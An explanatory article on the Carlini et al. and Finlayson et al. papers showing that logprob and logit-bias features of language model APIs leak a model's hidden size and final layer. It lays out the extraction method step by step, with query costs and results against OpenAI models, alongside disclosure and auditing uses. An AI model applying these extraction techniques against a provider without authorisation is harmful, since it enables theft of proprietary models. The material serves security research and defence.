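# Finlayson et al. and Carlini et al. on what language model APIs leak

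## How token scores reveal a model's final layer

A language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the internal design of their models secret but sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send in a prompt and get text back. In March 2024, two research teams independently showed that OpenAI's API revealed part of that design. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, estimated the width of one OpenAI model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), from Google DeepMind, several universities and OpenAI itself, measured the width of five models and copied the final layer of two, up to an unknown change of coordinates. OpenAI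 has since changed its API, but the property both teams exploited is still standard in language models and takes only a little linear algebra to understand.

### From internal vector to probabilities

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The full set of tokens is its vocabulary. To generate each token, the network spends most of its computation condensing the text so far into a single list of numbers, the internal vector h. The length of h is the hidden dimension, d, which Finlayson and colleagues call the embedding size.

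The final layer is a matrix W with one row for each token and d columns. Papers call it the projection matrix or the softmax matrix. Multiplying it by h gives every token a raw score, its logit:

z = Wh

To get the logit of token i, the model multiplies row i of W by h, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total over all v tokens in the vocabulary:

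p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_v))

Many APIs return the logarithm of this probability, or logprob, y_i = z_i − S, where S is the logarithm of the denominator. S changes from prompt to prompt, but within one prompt it is the same for every token. A full output consists of the scores or probabilities of all v tokens at one step.

The vocabulary size, v, is much larger than the hidden dimension, d. Carlini and colleagues put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens. In the original LLaMA models, whose design Meta published, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the hidden dimension ranges from 4,096 to 8,192. A large vocabulary is useful because common words then take one token instead of several. A large hidden dimension requires more computation, since every layer of the network has to process vectors of that length. Raising d to match a vocabulary of 100,000 would put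 ten billion numbers in the final layer alone, compared with roughly 400 million when d is 4,096.

### Why outputs fill so little of the available space

A full output is a list of 100,000 numbers, so one might expect it to vary in 100,000 independent ways. It can't. Write the columns of W as c_1 to c_d, each a list of v numbers. Multiplying W by h is the same as mixing those columns, with the entries of h as the weights:

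Wh = h_1 c_1 + h_2 c_2 + … + h_d c_d

Every logit vector is a weighted sum of the same d columns, whatever the prompt and however complicated the network that computed h. All the logit vectors a model can produce therefore lie in a space of at most d dimensions, so among any d + 1 of them, at least one is a weighted sum of the others.

A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the hidden dimension is two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts lead to three internal vectors:

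| Internal vector h | Logits Wh | Logits minus token 1's logit |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) | (0, −1, 1, −1) |
| (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) | (0, 2, 3, −3) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 4, 7, −1) | (0, 1, 4, −4) |

The third list of logits is the sum of the first two. Someone who saw only the middle column, without knowing W or h, could still notice that the third output added no new direction. If every further output were also a weighted sum of the first two, the hidden dimension would have to be two.

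However, APIs return logprobs rather than logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so querying for probabilities can reveal only the differences between logits. Logprobs also don't add up the way logits do. In the toy model, S is about 3.49 for the first prompt, 4.35 for the second and 7.07 for the third. Since 3.49 plus 4.35 is not 7.07, the third list of logprobs differs from the sum of the first two by 0.78 in every position.

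Subtracting one fixed token's score from all the others removes S but preserves the relation. In the right-hand column of the table, the third row is still the sum of the first two. This works for any model, because subtracting token 1's logit from every logit has the same effect as subtracting the first row of W from every row. The new matrix still has d columns, so the argument about mixing columns still applies. Finlayson and colleagues remove S by subtracting the average logprob instead of one token's.

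Yang, Dai and colleagues described this limit before either team, in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), and named it the softmax bottleneck. They also proved that shifting each output by its own constant changes the number of independent directions by at most one, so a count on raw logprobs that doesn't correct for the shift would be off by at most one. They were interested in how well models can represent language, not in security. They suspected that real language varies in many more directions than d, in which case a model with a narrow final layer could never match it, and they proposed blending several softmaxes to get around the problem.

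Developers mostly kept the ordinary design. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, observe that new model architectures differ a great deal in their inner layers but still end in one linear layer followed by a softmax. One reason may be that the bottleneck limits what a model can express less than Yang and colleagues feared. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took about 84,000 snippets of training text, counted which tokens followed each, and found that 2,560 dimensions could reproduce those frequencies more closely than the trained models he tested did. It is unclear whether this would hold for a much larger sample. Godey and Artzi argue that the real problem is in training, where the narrow layer discards most of the error signal that should reach the rest of the network. If they are right, developers have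 a reason unrelated to secrecy to replace the final layer.

### Counting the dimensions

Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no output is ever an exact mix of the others. Both teams therefore computed singular values, which show how many independent directions the columns of a matrix vary in and how strongly they vary in each. For the three toy outputs, the singular values are about 10.7, 2.4 and 0, so all the variation is in two directions. A little rounding error would make the last value tiny instead of zero, but the count of two would still be obvious.

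Carlini and colleagues turned this into a procedure. They sent the model more random prompts than its hidden dimension could plausibly be, stacked the full outputs into a matrix, sorted the singular values from largest to smallest, and looked for the place where one value was many times larger than the next. They illustrated it on Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose hidden dimension is 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every singular value was substantial and there was no such drop. Prompts beyond that number added only negligible values, and the sharpest drop fell within one place of 2,048.

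The count gives the number of directions a model uses, which can be smaller than the length of h. For GPT-2 Small, an older open model from OpenAI with a hidden dimension of 768, the procedure returned 757. Carlini and colleagues inspected the model and found that the missing directions were so faint that low-precision arithmetic erased them. At higher precision, all 768 appeared. An outsider studying a secret model can't make this check, but an error this small would hardly affect an estimate of the model's size.

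### Reading tokens outside the top five

All of this assumes full outputs, which commercial APIs did not provide. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens before the softmax. Customers used this setting, called logit bias, to ban words or steer the text, but they could also use it to push any token into the top five and see its logprob.

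The visible logprob isn't simply the original one plus the bias, because raising one token's logit also raises the total that the softmax divides by. The way out is to read a second token at the same time. Call the obscure token i, and let the reference token R be the one the model ranks first when there is no bias. Add B to token i only, and write S′ for the logarithm of the new total. The API then returns

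y_i = z_i + B − S′

y_R = z_R − S′

Subtracting the second line from the first removes S′, and rearranging gives

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Suppose the bias B is 15 and the API returns logprobs of −0.05 for token i and −3.05 for R. The logprobs differ by 3, so z_i − z_R is 3 − 15 = −12. Without the bias, token i is about 160,000 times less likely than R, so its logprob would not appear in an ordinary response.

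(The corresponding equation in Carlini and colleagues has the opposite sign on B, apparently a misprint. With the numbers above it would place token i's logit 18 above that of R, which is impossible if R was the top token to begin with. The formula in Finlayson and colleagues agrees with the derivation here.)

The reference token takes up one of the five visible places, so each call yields four new logits, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 calls per prompt. In *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, Finlayson derives a variant that needs no reference token. It uses all five places, which would reduce the total to 20,000 calls. Both teams found that such a variant works poorly in practice. A large bias pushes the combined probability of the five tokens so close to 1 that the formula depends on a remainder too small to measure well.

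Finding only the hidden dimension, d, takes far fewer calls. Carlini et al. point out that the number of independent directions stays the same when only part of the vocabulary is used, provided that part contains more than d tokens. For a model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, about 2,100 tokens on each of 2,100 prompts are enough. At four tokens per call, that takes a little over a million calls, which is a modest number for a script.

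*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already used logit bias to recover full outputs, but for a different purpose: reconstructing prompts that a service hides from its users. Its main method works even when an API returns no probabilities. It searches for the smallest bias that makes a token the model's first choice, which equals the gap between that token's logit and the top one. Each guess takes one call and halves the remaining range, so finding a gap between 0 and 100 to within a millionth takes about 27 calls per token. The paper also gives a faster method for APIs that show the top two probabilities, which takes one call per token. The reference-token trick reduces this to one call for every four tokens.

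### One discovery under two names

Finlayson and colleagues describe what they recovered as the model image, the set of all outputs that the final layer can produce. Carlini and colleagues describe what they recovered as the projection matrix "up to symmetries". The toy model shows why these hold the same information.

Take the first two toy outputs and set them side by side as columns. The result is a matrix with rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (1, −2). It equals W times a small square matrix G, whose columns are the internal vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3). An outsider never sees the internal vectors and so doesn't know G. But G is invertible, because neither of its columns is a multiple of the other, and multiplying W by an invertible matrix only remixes its columns. The two columns of WG therefore span exactly the same plane as the two columns of W, and that plane is the model image. It works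 in the other direction too: anyone who has the image can choose a basis for it, and every possible basis is W times some invertible matrix. In a real model G has d rows and d columns. Carlini and colleagues take their basis from the singular value computation instead of picking out d particular outputs, which changes G and nothing else. (When the data are logprobs, W here means the matrix of differences, with the reference token's row subtracted.)

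An outsider cannot find W itself from the outputs. A second toy model with final layer WG and internal vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for the same three prompts would produce exactly the logits in the table. Carlini and colleagues proved that the same ambiguity exists in transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. One can always adjust the earlier layers to compensate for such a change to the final layer, so that both versions give the same outputs for every query.

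Most models rescale the internal vector to a standard length just before the final layer. Only rotations and reflections preserve lengths, so G has about d²/2 unknown numbers rather than the roughly d² of an arbitrary invertible matrix. Carlini and colleagues found a way to use this and tested it on a very small open model, but they considered it impractical for large commercial models because the computation grows so fast with d.

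## How Carlini et al. extracted the layer and warned providers

Long before 2024, researchers had copied small neural networks by querying them and working out their internal numbers, or weights, from the answers, an attack known as model stealing. The most exact methods started at a network's input and worked toward its output. They needed inputs that could take any numerical value, very precise outputs, and networks built from one simple kind of unit. Language models accept only tokens, contain many other components, and are orders of magnitude larger than anything these methods had copied. Most specialists, including Carlini and colleagues, had dismissed the possibility of such attacks on commercial systems.

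In 2020 the team thought of starting with the final layer instead of the first, but found nothing interesting to do with the idea. They realized only in October 2023 that it would work on the APIs behind products such as ChatGPT. They had a proof of concept in November, began warning providers in December, and published on March 11, 2024.

### Copying the matrix

Counting the large singular values gives the hidden dimension, d. The same computation also produces a copy of the final layer. Put the collected outputs side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Singular value decomposition splits Q into three factors:

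Q = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the space of outputs. Σ contains the singular values, and V shows how much of each direction goes into each output. The attacker keeps the d directions with substantial singular values and discards the rest as rounding error.

Every output is also W times an internal vector, so Q = WH, where the columns of H are the internal vectors that the attacker never sees. Multiplying both expressions for Q by V cancels Vᵀ in the first one and leaves

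UΣ = WHV = WG

The left side of the equation, which the attacker knows in full, equals the true final layer multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix, G = HV. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 2,048, that reduces the number of unknowns from about 205 million to about 4 million.

Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can find G completely from the outputs. Their proof relies on how a transformer's layers are connected. Each layer reads a running version of the internal vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Suppose someone changes every layer so that it multiplies the vector it reads by S⁻¹ and its result by S, where S is an invertible matrix. The running vector is now S times what it was. If the final layer becomes WS⁻¹, the logits are WS⁻¹Sh = Wh, exactly as before.

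Real transformers complicate this because they normalize the running vector before each layer uses it. Normalizing before applying S gives a different result from normalizing afterward, unless S is a rotation or reflection. LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, also subtracts the average entry from the vector, so S must be compatible with that step too. Carlini et al. checked each of these cases and found that some ambiguity always remains.

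### Narrowing the unknown to a rotation

An attacker can use normalization to narrow down G, and the idea is easiest to see in two dimensions. Normalized internal vectors lie on a circle, and the final layer stretches that circle into an ellipse. An ellipse centered on the origin satisfies

ax² + bxy + cy² = 1

so three observed points are normally enough to solve for a, b and c. Knowing the ellipse, the attacker can calculate a transformation that squeezes it back into a circle. The one thing left to find is how far the circle has been turned, and a circle looks the same however far one turns it.

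In d dimensions the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid with d(d + 1)/2 coefficients. For d = 2,048 that is about 2.1 million unknowns, and writing out the equations takes a table of more than four trillion numbers. In the conference proceedings version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues described this method but did not run it. In an updated version, which added Itay Yona as an author, they relaxed some of the assumptions and showed the method working on Pythia-14M, a tiny open model.

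Later work has confirmed that the method scales badly. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) estimates that the attack needs roughly d³ API calls and d⁶ computing time, and judges it infeasible for large enough models with known techniques. At four tokens per call, a model with d = 2,048 would need about a billion calls, while about a million are enough to find d. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) gives a lower exponent for the computing time but still describes the attack as demanding in practice. It also points out that the resources required grow polynomially, so they make the attack difficult but don't rule it out.

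There may be another way to determine G. The impossibility proof assumes that weights can take any value, but companies often store them in only 4 or 8 bits, which allows 16 or 256 values. Of the infinitely many matrices WG, the true one should be the only one whose entries are all allowed values. Carlini and colleagues suggested searching for it but didn't try. Problems of this type are NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient method is known for the worst cases, though particular cases may be easier.

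### Tests on six open models

The team first tested the copying on models whose weights are public. They computed the G that best aligned their copy with the true matrix, then measured the typical remaining difference between entries. An attacker couldn't do this check, since it requires the true matrix.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered | Typical error in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
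| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

For comparison, the typical error between the true weights and those of a randomly initialized model is 0.02, so the copies were roughly 30 to 700 times closer. (The paper gives the improvement as more than 100 to 500 times, which is too generous for the two GPT-2 models.)

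The result for GPT-2 Small reflects the faint directions it loses to low-precision arithmetic. In their blog post, Carlini and colleagues attribute the missing dimension in Pythia 1.4B to its normalization. Normalization can't fully explain it, because Pythia 6.9B belongs to the same family and its result was exact.

They also repeated the dimension count on LLaMA 7B after compressing its weights to 8 bits and then to 4. They got the same answer with the same number of queries, so the rounding companies use to save memory does not protect against this attack.

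### Getting more from each call

The reference-token method yields four logits per call, and when a call generates a single token, most of the cost is overhead. GPT-3.5 Turbo added seven tokens to every request, so an attacker paid for nine tokens to learn four logits. Carlini and colleagues reduced the cost per logit by making the model repeat itself. They gave one token a bias large enough that the model would always choose it, and gave four others a slightly smaller bias, so that they appeared in the visible top five but were never chosen. Each repetition lengthened the text, which in effect created a new prompt, and the API returned the four tokens' logprobs each time. With ten repetitions, an attacker would pay for 18 tokens and learn 40 logits.

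The team also considered a more restricted API that returns only the top token's logprob and allows only a bias of 0 or −1. Giving an unlikely token a bias of −1 lowers its probability and slightly raises the top token's. The attacker can work out the unlikely token's original probability from the size of that rise. The top logprob rises by about 0.006 if the original probability was 1 percent, but by only about 0.0000006 if it was one in a million, a change easily lost in rounding. This variant was the least precise of the six they compared.

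Three more variants need no logprobs, only the token the model picks. The simplest is a binary search on one token at a time, like the one Morris and colleagues had described. Searching on many tokens at once is more efficient. The attacker sets biases on up to 300 tokens and sees which one the model picks. Its biased logit must be at least as high as each of the others', so one answer gives up to 299 comparisons that narrow the range in which the logits can lie. The best version sets the biases so that each token has a similar chance of being picked, because an answer the attacker could have predicted carries little information.

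With logprobs, the best method took 0.25 queries per logit and matched the true values to about 23 binary digits. Without them, the best method took 3.7 queries per logit and matched 18 digits. Hiding logprobs therefore doesn't stop the attack, but the attacker needs about fifteen times as many queries and gets somewhat less accurate results. Because a choice among 300 tokens conveys at most about eight bits, the team calculated that the best method without logprobs was within a factor of two of the theoretical minimum number of queries.

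### OpenAI's models

For their test on commercial models, Carlini and colleagues chose five from OpenAI because these were the only ones they could get permission to attack in advance. The five were ada and babbage, two small models from the GPT-3 family; babbage-002, a later model; and two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT. Google's PaLM-2, which the abstract mentions, was also vulnerable, but the paper contains no measurements of it.

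| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not extracted; estimated at $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not extracted; estimated at $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not extracted; estimated at $8,000 |

Extracting the matrix costs more than finding the dimension because it requires a logit for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and helped the team check the two extracted matrices. Their typical errors were 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, close to the errors for the GPT-2 models. Until then, outsiders had estimated the sizes of OpenAI's models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose size was public.

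The paper is unclear about how many models the team extracted the whole layer from. One sentence in the main text states that the extraction worked on all five, but the notes to the results table state that the team did not carry it out on the last three, to protect the weights. The abstract's estimate of under $2,000 to copy GPT-3.5 Turbo's matrix is for the instruct version. The estimate for the chat version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, is four times as high.

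The team also used the outputs of ada and babbage to determine which kind of normalization the models use. They subtracted the average output from every output and counted the dimensions again. The count should fall by one with LayerNorm and stay the same with RMSNorm, its main alternative. It fell for both models, so the team concluded that they use LayerNorm. They couldn't repeat the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo because they had already deleted the data by the time they thought of the test.

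### Warning the providers

In December 2023, Carlini and colleagues notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several other popular services in case a variant of the attack worked there. They then waited the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow for repairs.

OpenAI approved the experiments on its models before the team ran them. After confirming the results, the team destroyed all the data from the attack. They agreed with OpenAI to publish the dimensions of ada, babbage and babbage-002, which the company had since retired. They left out the dimensions of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models at OpenAI's request. Finlayson and colleagues, who were under no such agreement, published an estimate for one of those models that same month.

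Google changed its API at the end of the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, eight days before the paper came out. Both companies restricted the combination of logit bias and logprobs, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible.

Waiting longer to publish would probably have achieved little. During the waiting period, two other works appeared that used similar formulas to recover logits, one of them by several members of the same team. In their impact statement, Carlini and colleagues argue that malicious actors were likely to find such a simple attack whether or not anyone published it, citing its independent discovery by Finlayson and colleagues as evidence. In July 2024 their paper won one of ten Best Paper awards at the International Conference on Machine Learning (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners*, 2024).

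### Limits of the attack

Carlini and colleagues did not expect anyone to copy a whole commercial model this way. The method works only because the final layer is purely linear. The layers beneath it also apply nonlinear functions, and a single one breaks the argument about counting directions. They saw no obvious way to extract even a second layer. The problem was still open two years later, when *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) called what can be learned about the layer underneath the "genuinely hard question".

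Carlini et al. did not claim that anyone could do immediate practical harm with the final layer. They thought that having it might make other attacks easier, or that comparing the layer before and after customization could reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works, but they tested neither idea. They also left open whether stealing the layer hurts a company any more than distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on the answers of the company's model without access to its weights.

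## How Finlayson et al. estimated a model's size and proposed auditing

Finlayson and colleagues queried OpenAI's API between February 1 and 19, 2024, about two weeks before the company changed it, and published on March 14, three days after Carlini and colleagues. They tested version 0125 of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later release than the two Carlini's team had measured. They wanted to know its width and were at least as interested in what customers could do with the model image.

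### Getting consistent answers from the API

The first problem for Finlayson et al. was that the API could return slightly different logprobs for the same query. They suspected that OpenAI was running several copies of the model on different hardware. Collecting a full output takes thousands of calls, so without care the result would mix scores from several copies. Such a mixture generally lies outside the model image and therefore looks like an extra dimension.

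The team assumed that each prompt had a small number of possible outputs, n, and that the API picked one of them at random each time. To tell which one they had received, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the other three visible places for biased tokens. Biasing other tokens lowers the logprobs of the top two by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. If the gap is 1.203 in one output and 1.206 in another, the attacker can use it to tell which output a response belongs to. The attacker sorts the responses this way and keeps querying until one output is complete.

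This makes the attack slower. Each call yields three new scores instead of four, and with four versions, only about a quarter of the calls return any particular one. Scoring 100,000 tokens therefore takes 4 × 100,000 / 3, or about 133,000, calls per output, instead of 25,000 with the reference-token method. Carlini and colleagues don't seem to have had this problem, and Finlayson and colleagues suggested that Carlini's team may have had access to a more stable version of the API.

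### Completing an output from a small part of it

Once an attacker has the image, every further output is much cheaper. The toy model from the first section shows why. After subtracting token 1's logit, its first two prompts gave (0, −1, 1, −1) and (0, 2, 3, −3). Suppose an attacker knows these two outputs and, for a new prompt, reads only tokens 2 and 3, which score 1 and 4 relative to token 1. The new output must be a weighted sum of the two known ones, with some weights a and b:

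−a + 2b = 1

a + 3b = 4

The solution is a = 1 and b = 1, so the attacker can calculate token 4's score, −1 − 3 = −4, without requesting it. Applying softmax to (0, 1, 4, −4) gives probabilities of about 1.7, 4.7, 93.6 and 0.03 percent.

For a model with a width of 4,096, the attacker solves about 4,096 equations instead of two. Reading that many scores takes about 800 calls at five tokens per call, compared with 20,000 for the whole vocabulary. The more reliable reference-token method takes about 1,000 calls instead of 25,000, and the method for inconsistent APIs takes about 5,500 instead of 133,000. However, the attacker must first collect 4,096 full outputs by reading the score of every token in the vocabulary.

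Finlayson and colleagues thought this might be the most dangerous consequence of their work. Any attack that relies on full outputs, including some ways of training an imitation of a model, would become about 25 times cheaper for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The shortcut would also help reconstruct hidden prompts, as Morris and colleagues had done. Finlayson's team proposed giving the reconstruction program the few thousand weights instead of 100,000 scores so it could use several outputs at once, but left this for future work.

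### What the cost figures measure

The paper estimates the price of collecting the whole image with each method:

| Method | Calls per full output | Price of the image |
|---|---|---|
| No logprobs | 800,000 | $16,384 |
| Five new tokens per call | 20,000 | $410 |
| Four new tokens per call | 25,000 | $512 |
| Three new tokens per call, four versions of each output | 133,000 | $2,724 |

These are rough calculations for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, and they all work out to $5 per million calls. The first row appears too low because it is based on eight calls per token. A binary search needs about 27, which would raise the price to about $55,000.

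The abstract gives a different cost for GPT-3.5 Turbo, under $1,000, but doesn't link it to any of these methods. That would cover finding the whole image only if the API gave consistent answers, which OpenAI's didn't. Finding the width alone would cost much less, because it doesn't require the whole vocabulary. Reading 6,000 tokens on each of 6,000 prompts with the slowest of the three logprob methods would take 48 million calls, or about $240 at the same rate.

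### The width of GPT-3.5 Turbo

Finlayson et al. first tested their method on open Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024. In each case, the singular values dropped sharply at the index equal to the model's width.

They then collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. They took this as an upper limit on the model's width, because faulty outputs can add directions but not remove them. Model widths are usually powers of two or sums of powers of two, which suggested either 4,096 or 4,608 (4,096 + 512). They thought 4,096 was more likely. If so, more than 500 of their outputs, or at least 8 percent, must have been corrupted.

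Erdil (2024) made a case for a width of 4,608 in *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That width would suit Nvidia's A100 chip, which divides large matrix multiplications among 108 processors, because 4,608 (512 × 9) and 108 are both multiples of 9. Erdil thought there was about an even chance that 4,608 was the true width.

A width of 4,608 fits the measurement better, since it lies inside the observed range and requires at most about 40 spurious directions. The argument from hardware is weaker, because 4,096 is a common width among published models. Even knowing the secret widths of the two versions that Carlini and colleagues measured might not settle the question, since version 0125 could have had a different width.

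### From width to parameter count

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Width only partly determines it. Erdil estimates the parameter count of an ordinary model as roughly 10 times the number of layers times the square of the width. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so the formula gives 5.4 billion, somewhat below the 7 billion in its name. A model of the same width with 64 layers would have about twice as many parameters.

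Finlayson and colleagues could not count the model's layers. They estimated that it had about 7 billion parameters because most known models with a width of 4,096 have about that many, and a very different number would make the network unusually narrow or wide for its size. Earlier estimates, which they describe as hearsay, were mostly higher. They pointed out that OpenAI could have replaced the model with a smaller one over time, since OpenAI updated it periodically and the model's running costs had fallen.

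They also noted that mixture-of-experts models are an exception. In these models, each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. All the experts read and write vectors of the same length, so a developer can add more without changing the width. Erdil thought it quite plausible that GPT-3.5 was such a model, in which case it probably had three or four times as many parameters in total as the width suggests.

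### The two papers side by side

| | Finlayson and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) and small Pythia models | Five OpenAI models and six open models |
| What they recovered | An estimate of the width | Five widths, plus the final layer of ada and babbage up to an unknown change of coordinates |
| Accuracy | Drop at 4,600–4,650, read as 4,096; no outside confirmation | OpenAI confirmed all five widths as exact |
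| Permission and notice | The paper describes neither | OpenAI gave permission; providers had about 90 days' notice |
| Publication | March 14, with the GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate | March 11, without the two GPT-3.5 Turbo widths |
| Stated purpose | To give customers tools for holding providers accountable | To show that model stealing works on commercial models, so that providers can defend against it |

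The papers also differ in how they would narrow down the final layer. Finlayson et al. looked at the rows of its matrix rather than the lengths of the internal vectors. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the rows all have similar lengths. Assuming the lengths are exactly equal might determine the matrix up to a rotation, but Finlayson et al. didn't test this.

### Checking up on a provider

Customers normally have to trust a company to tell them which model they are using and when it changes. Finlayson and colleagues proposed using the model's image to check, because the final layer constrains every output.

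In the toy model, token 3's score relative to token 1 is always the negative of token 4's. In the first section's three outputs, these scores were 1 and −1, 3 and −3, and 4 and −4. An output with scores of 2 and −5 can't have come from the toy model, whatever the prompt. A model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 has nearly 96,000 independent constraints like this one, so an unrelated model is extremely unlikely to satisfy them all. The image therefore serves as a signature, and a tester can check a single full output against it without knowing the prompt.

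(The same constraint puts token 1's logit exactly halfway between those of tokens 3 and 4. Token 1 can tie for first place but never win it. Large models may also have tokens that they can never rank first, and customers could use the image to find them.)

The team demonstrated the test on Pythia-70M, whose developers released checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They took an output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 and measured how closely the final layer of each checkpoint could reproduce it. Only the step-120,000 checkpoint could reproduce the output. The error was smaller for checkpoints closer to that step, but even the ones immediately before and after it clearly failed. So did every checkpoint of a larger Pythia model and of a similar model trained on data with the duplicates removed. Pythia-70M is very small, but the geometric argument applies equally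 to large models. The test also works with a set of collected outputs in place of the final layer, so the tester doesn't need the weights.

By repeating the same prompts over time, a customer could also learn what kind of change a company had made:

| Logits | Image | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left the final layer alone |
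| Changed | Changed in a few directions | A LoRA update |
| Changed | Changed more broadly | Further training of the whole model |

A hidden prompt is text that the company adds before the customer's own. It changes the internal vector but not the final layer, so the outputs change but stay within the same image. LoRA is a form of further training that takes little compute and changes a weight matrix in only a few directions. The third row is speculative because the team had no efficient way to recognize such a change. A LoRA update confined to the inner layers would also leave the image unchanged and look like a new hidden prompt.

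In an April 2024 talk, *How to Find ChatGPT's Hidden Size, and Other Low-rank Logit Tricks*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta imagined a company that passes off Meta's Llama 2 as its own model and disguises it with a hidden prompt. An auditor could catch the company because the model's outputs would still lie in Llama 2's image.

An accusation of this kind came five months later. Finlayson (2026) recounts it in a university lecture, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*. The developer of Reflection 70B announced it as the world's best open-source model, and days later a user alleged that its API was passing queries to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The image test would have been little help, because auditors had no practical way to get Claude's image for comparison. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic had never allowed logit-bias queries.

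Even when a reference image is available, a failed match doesn't rule out theft. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that a company could train a stolen model a little further, which would change its image.

### A signature that is harder to forge

An output can also match a model that didn't produce it, because anyone who extracts the model's image can fake outputs that lie in it. In the toy model, changing the 2 and −5 to 3.5 and −3.5 produces a fake that passes the test. In October 2025, the same three researchers proposed a stricter test in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*.

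It uses the ellipsoid from the previous section, which they call an ellipse. Genuine outputs lie on its surface, but an output that someone has adjusted to fit the image will almost certainly not lie on it.

The team tested this on four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They adjusted each model's outputs to lie in the images of the others, so that the older test could not tell them apart. In every case, the true model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its ellipse than the other models' outputs were. The test could even distinguish Olmo 2 from a checkpoint saved shortly before training ended.

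Every known method of forging this signature requires finding the ellipse. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the October 2025 paper estimates that this would take about 10.8 million outputs and cost $150,699 at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. That estimate assumes a width of 4,650, the upper limit. The cost grows roughly with the cube of the width, so it would be closer to $100,000 if the true width is 4,096.

A determined company could afford either sum, so the main protection against forgery is the computation that follows. At a width of 4,650, the equations for the ellipse would fill a table of more than 100 trillion numbers. The team timed their program on ellipses of up to 256 dimensions and extrapolated that finding the ellipse of a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. They warned readers not to take the extrapolation too literally, and they couldn't rule out a faster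 method of forgery.

Finlayson et al. suggested that a law could require companies to give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the company denied having produced it, the third party could check whether the logprobs lay on the company's ellipse. It would need only information about the final layer, not the rest of the model or the prompt. It would have to be trusted because anyone who knows the ellipse can also forge outputs. Someone could also splice genuine outputs from different conversations into a text that the model never produced. They suggested catching this by keeping a database of every output, which might be too expensive, or by using programs that reconstruct prompts to check whether each output fits the text before it.

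Changing a model's weights or altering its outputs erases the ellipse signature, just as it erases the image signature. The ellipse can show that an output came from a particular model, but a company can still hide the origin of a stolen model by making such changes.

The test also requires logprobs, so someone who has only the text of a conversation can't use it. In October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider whose customers could get logprobs, and only for a few models and through workarounds. In the 2026 lecture, Finlayson offered students proposals to debate, including a law requiring companies to provide token probabilities so that outsiders can audit their models.

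## OpenAI's API changes and the dispute over closing the leak

On March 3, 2024, OpenAI changed how its API handles logit bias. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer found that a bias still affected which token the model generated but no longer altered the logprobs the API returned.

This blocks the cheap method, which used a large bias to push obscure tokens into the visible top five. The API now calculates the visible logprobs as if the customer had added no bias, so a token that the model ranks 50,000th stays hidden. A customer in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, reported that by March 4 the API could also return 20 logprobs instead of five. Under the old rules, that would have let an attacker read 19 new logits per call instead of four.

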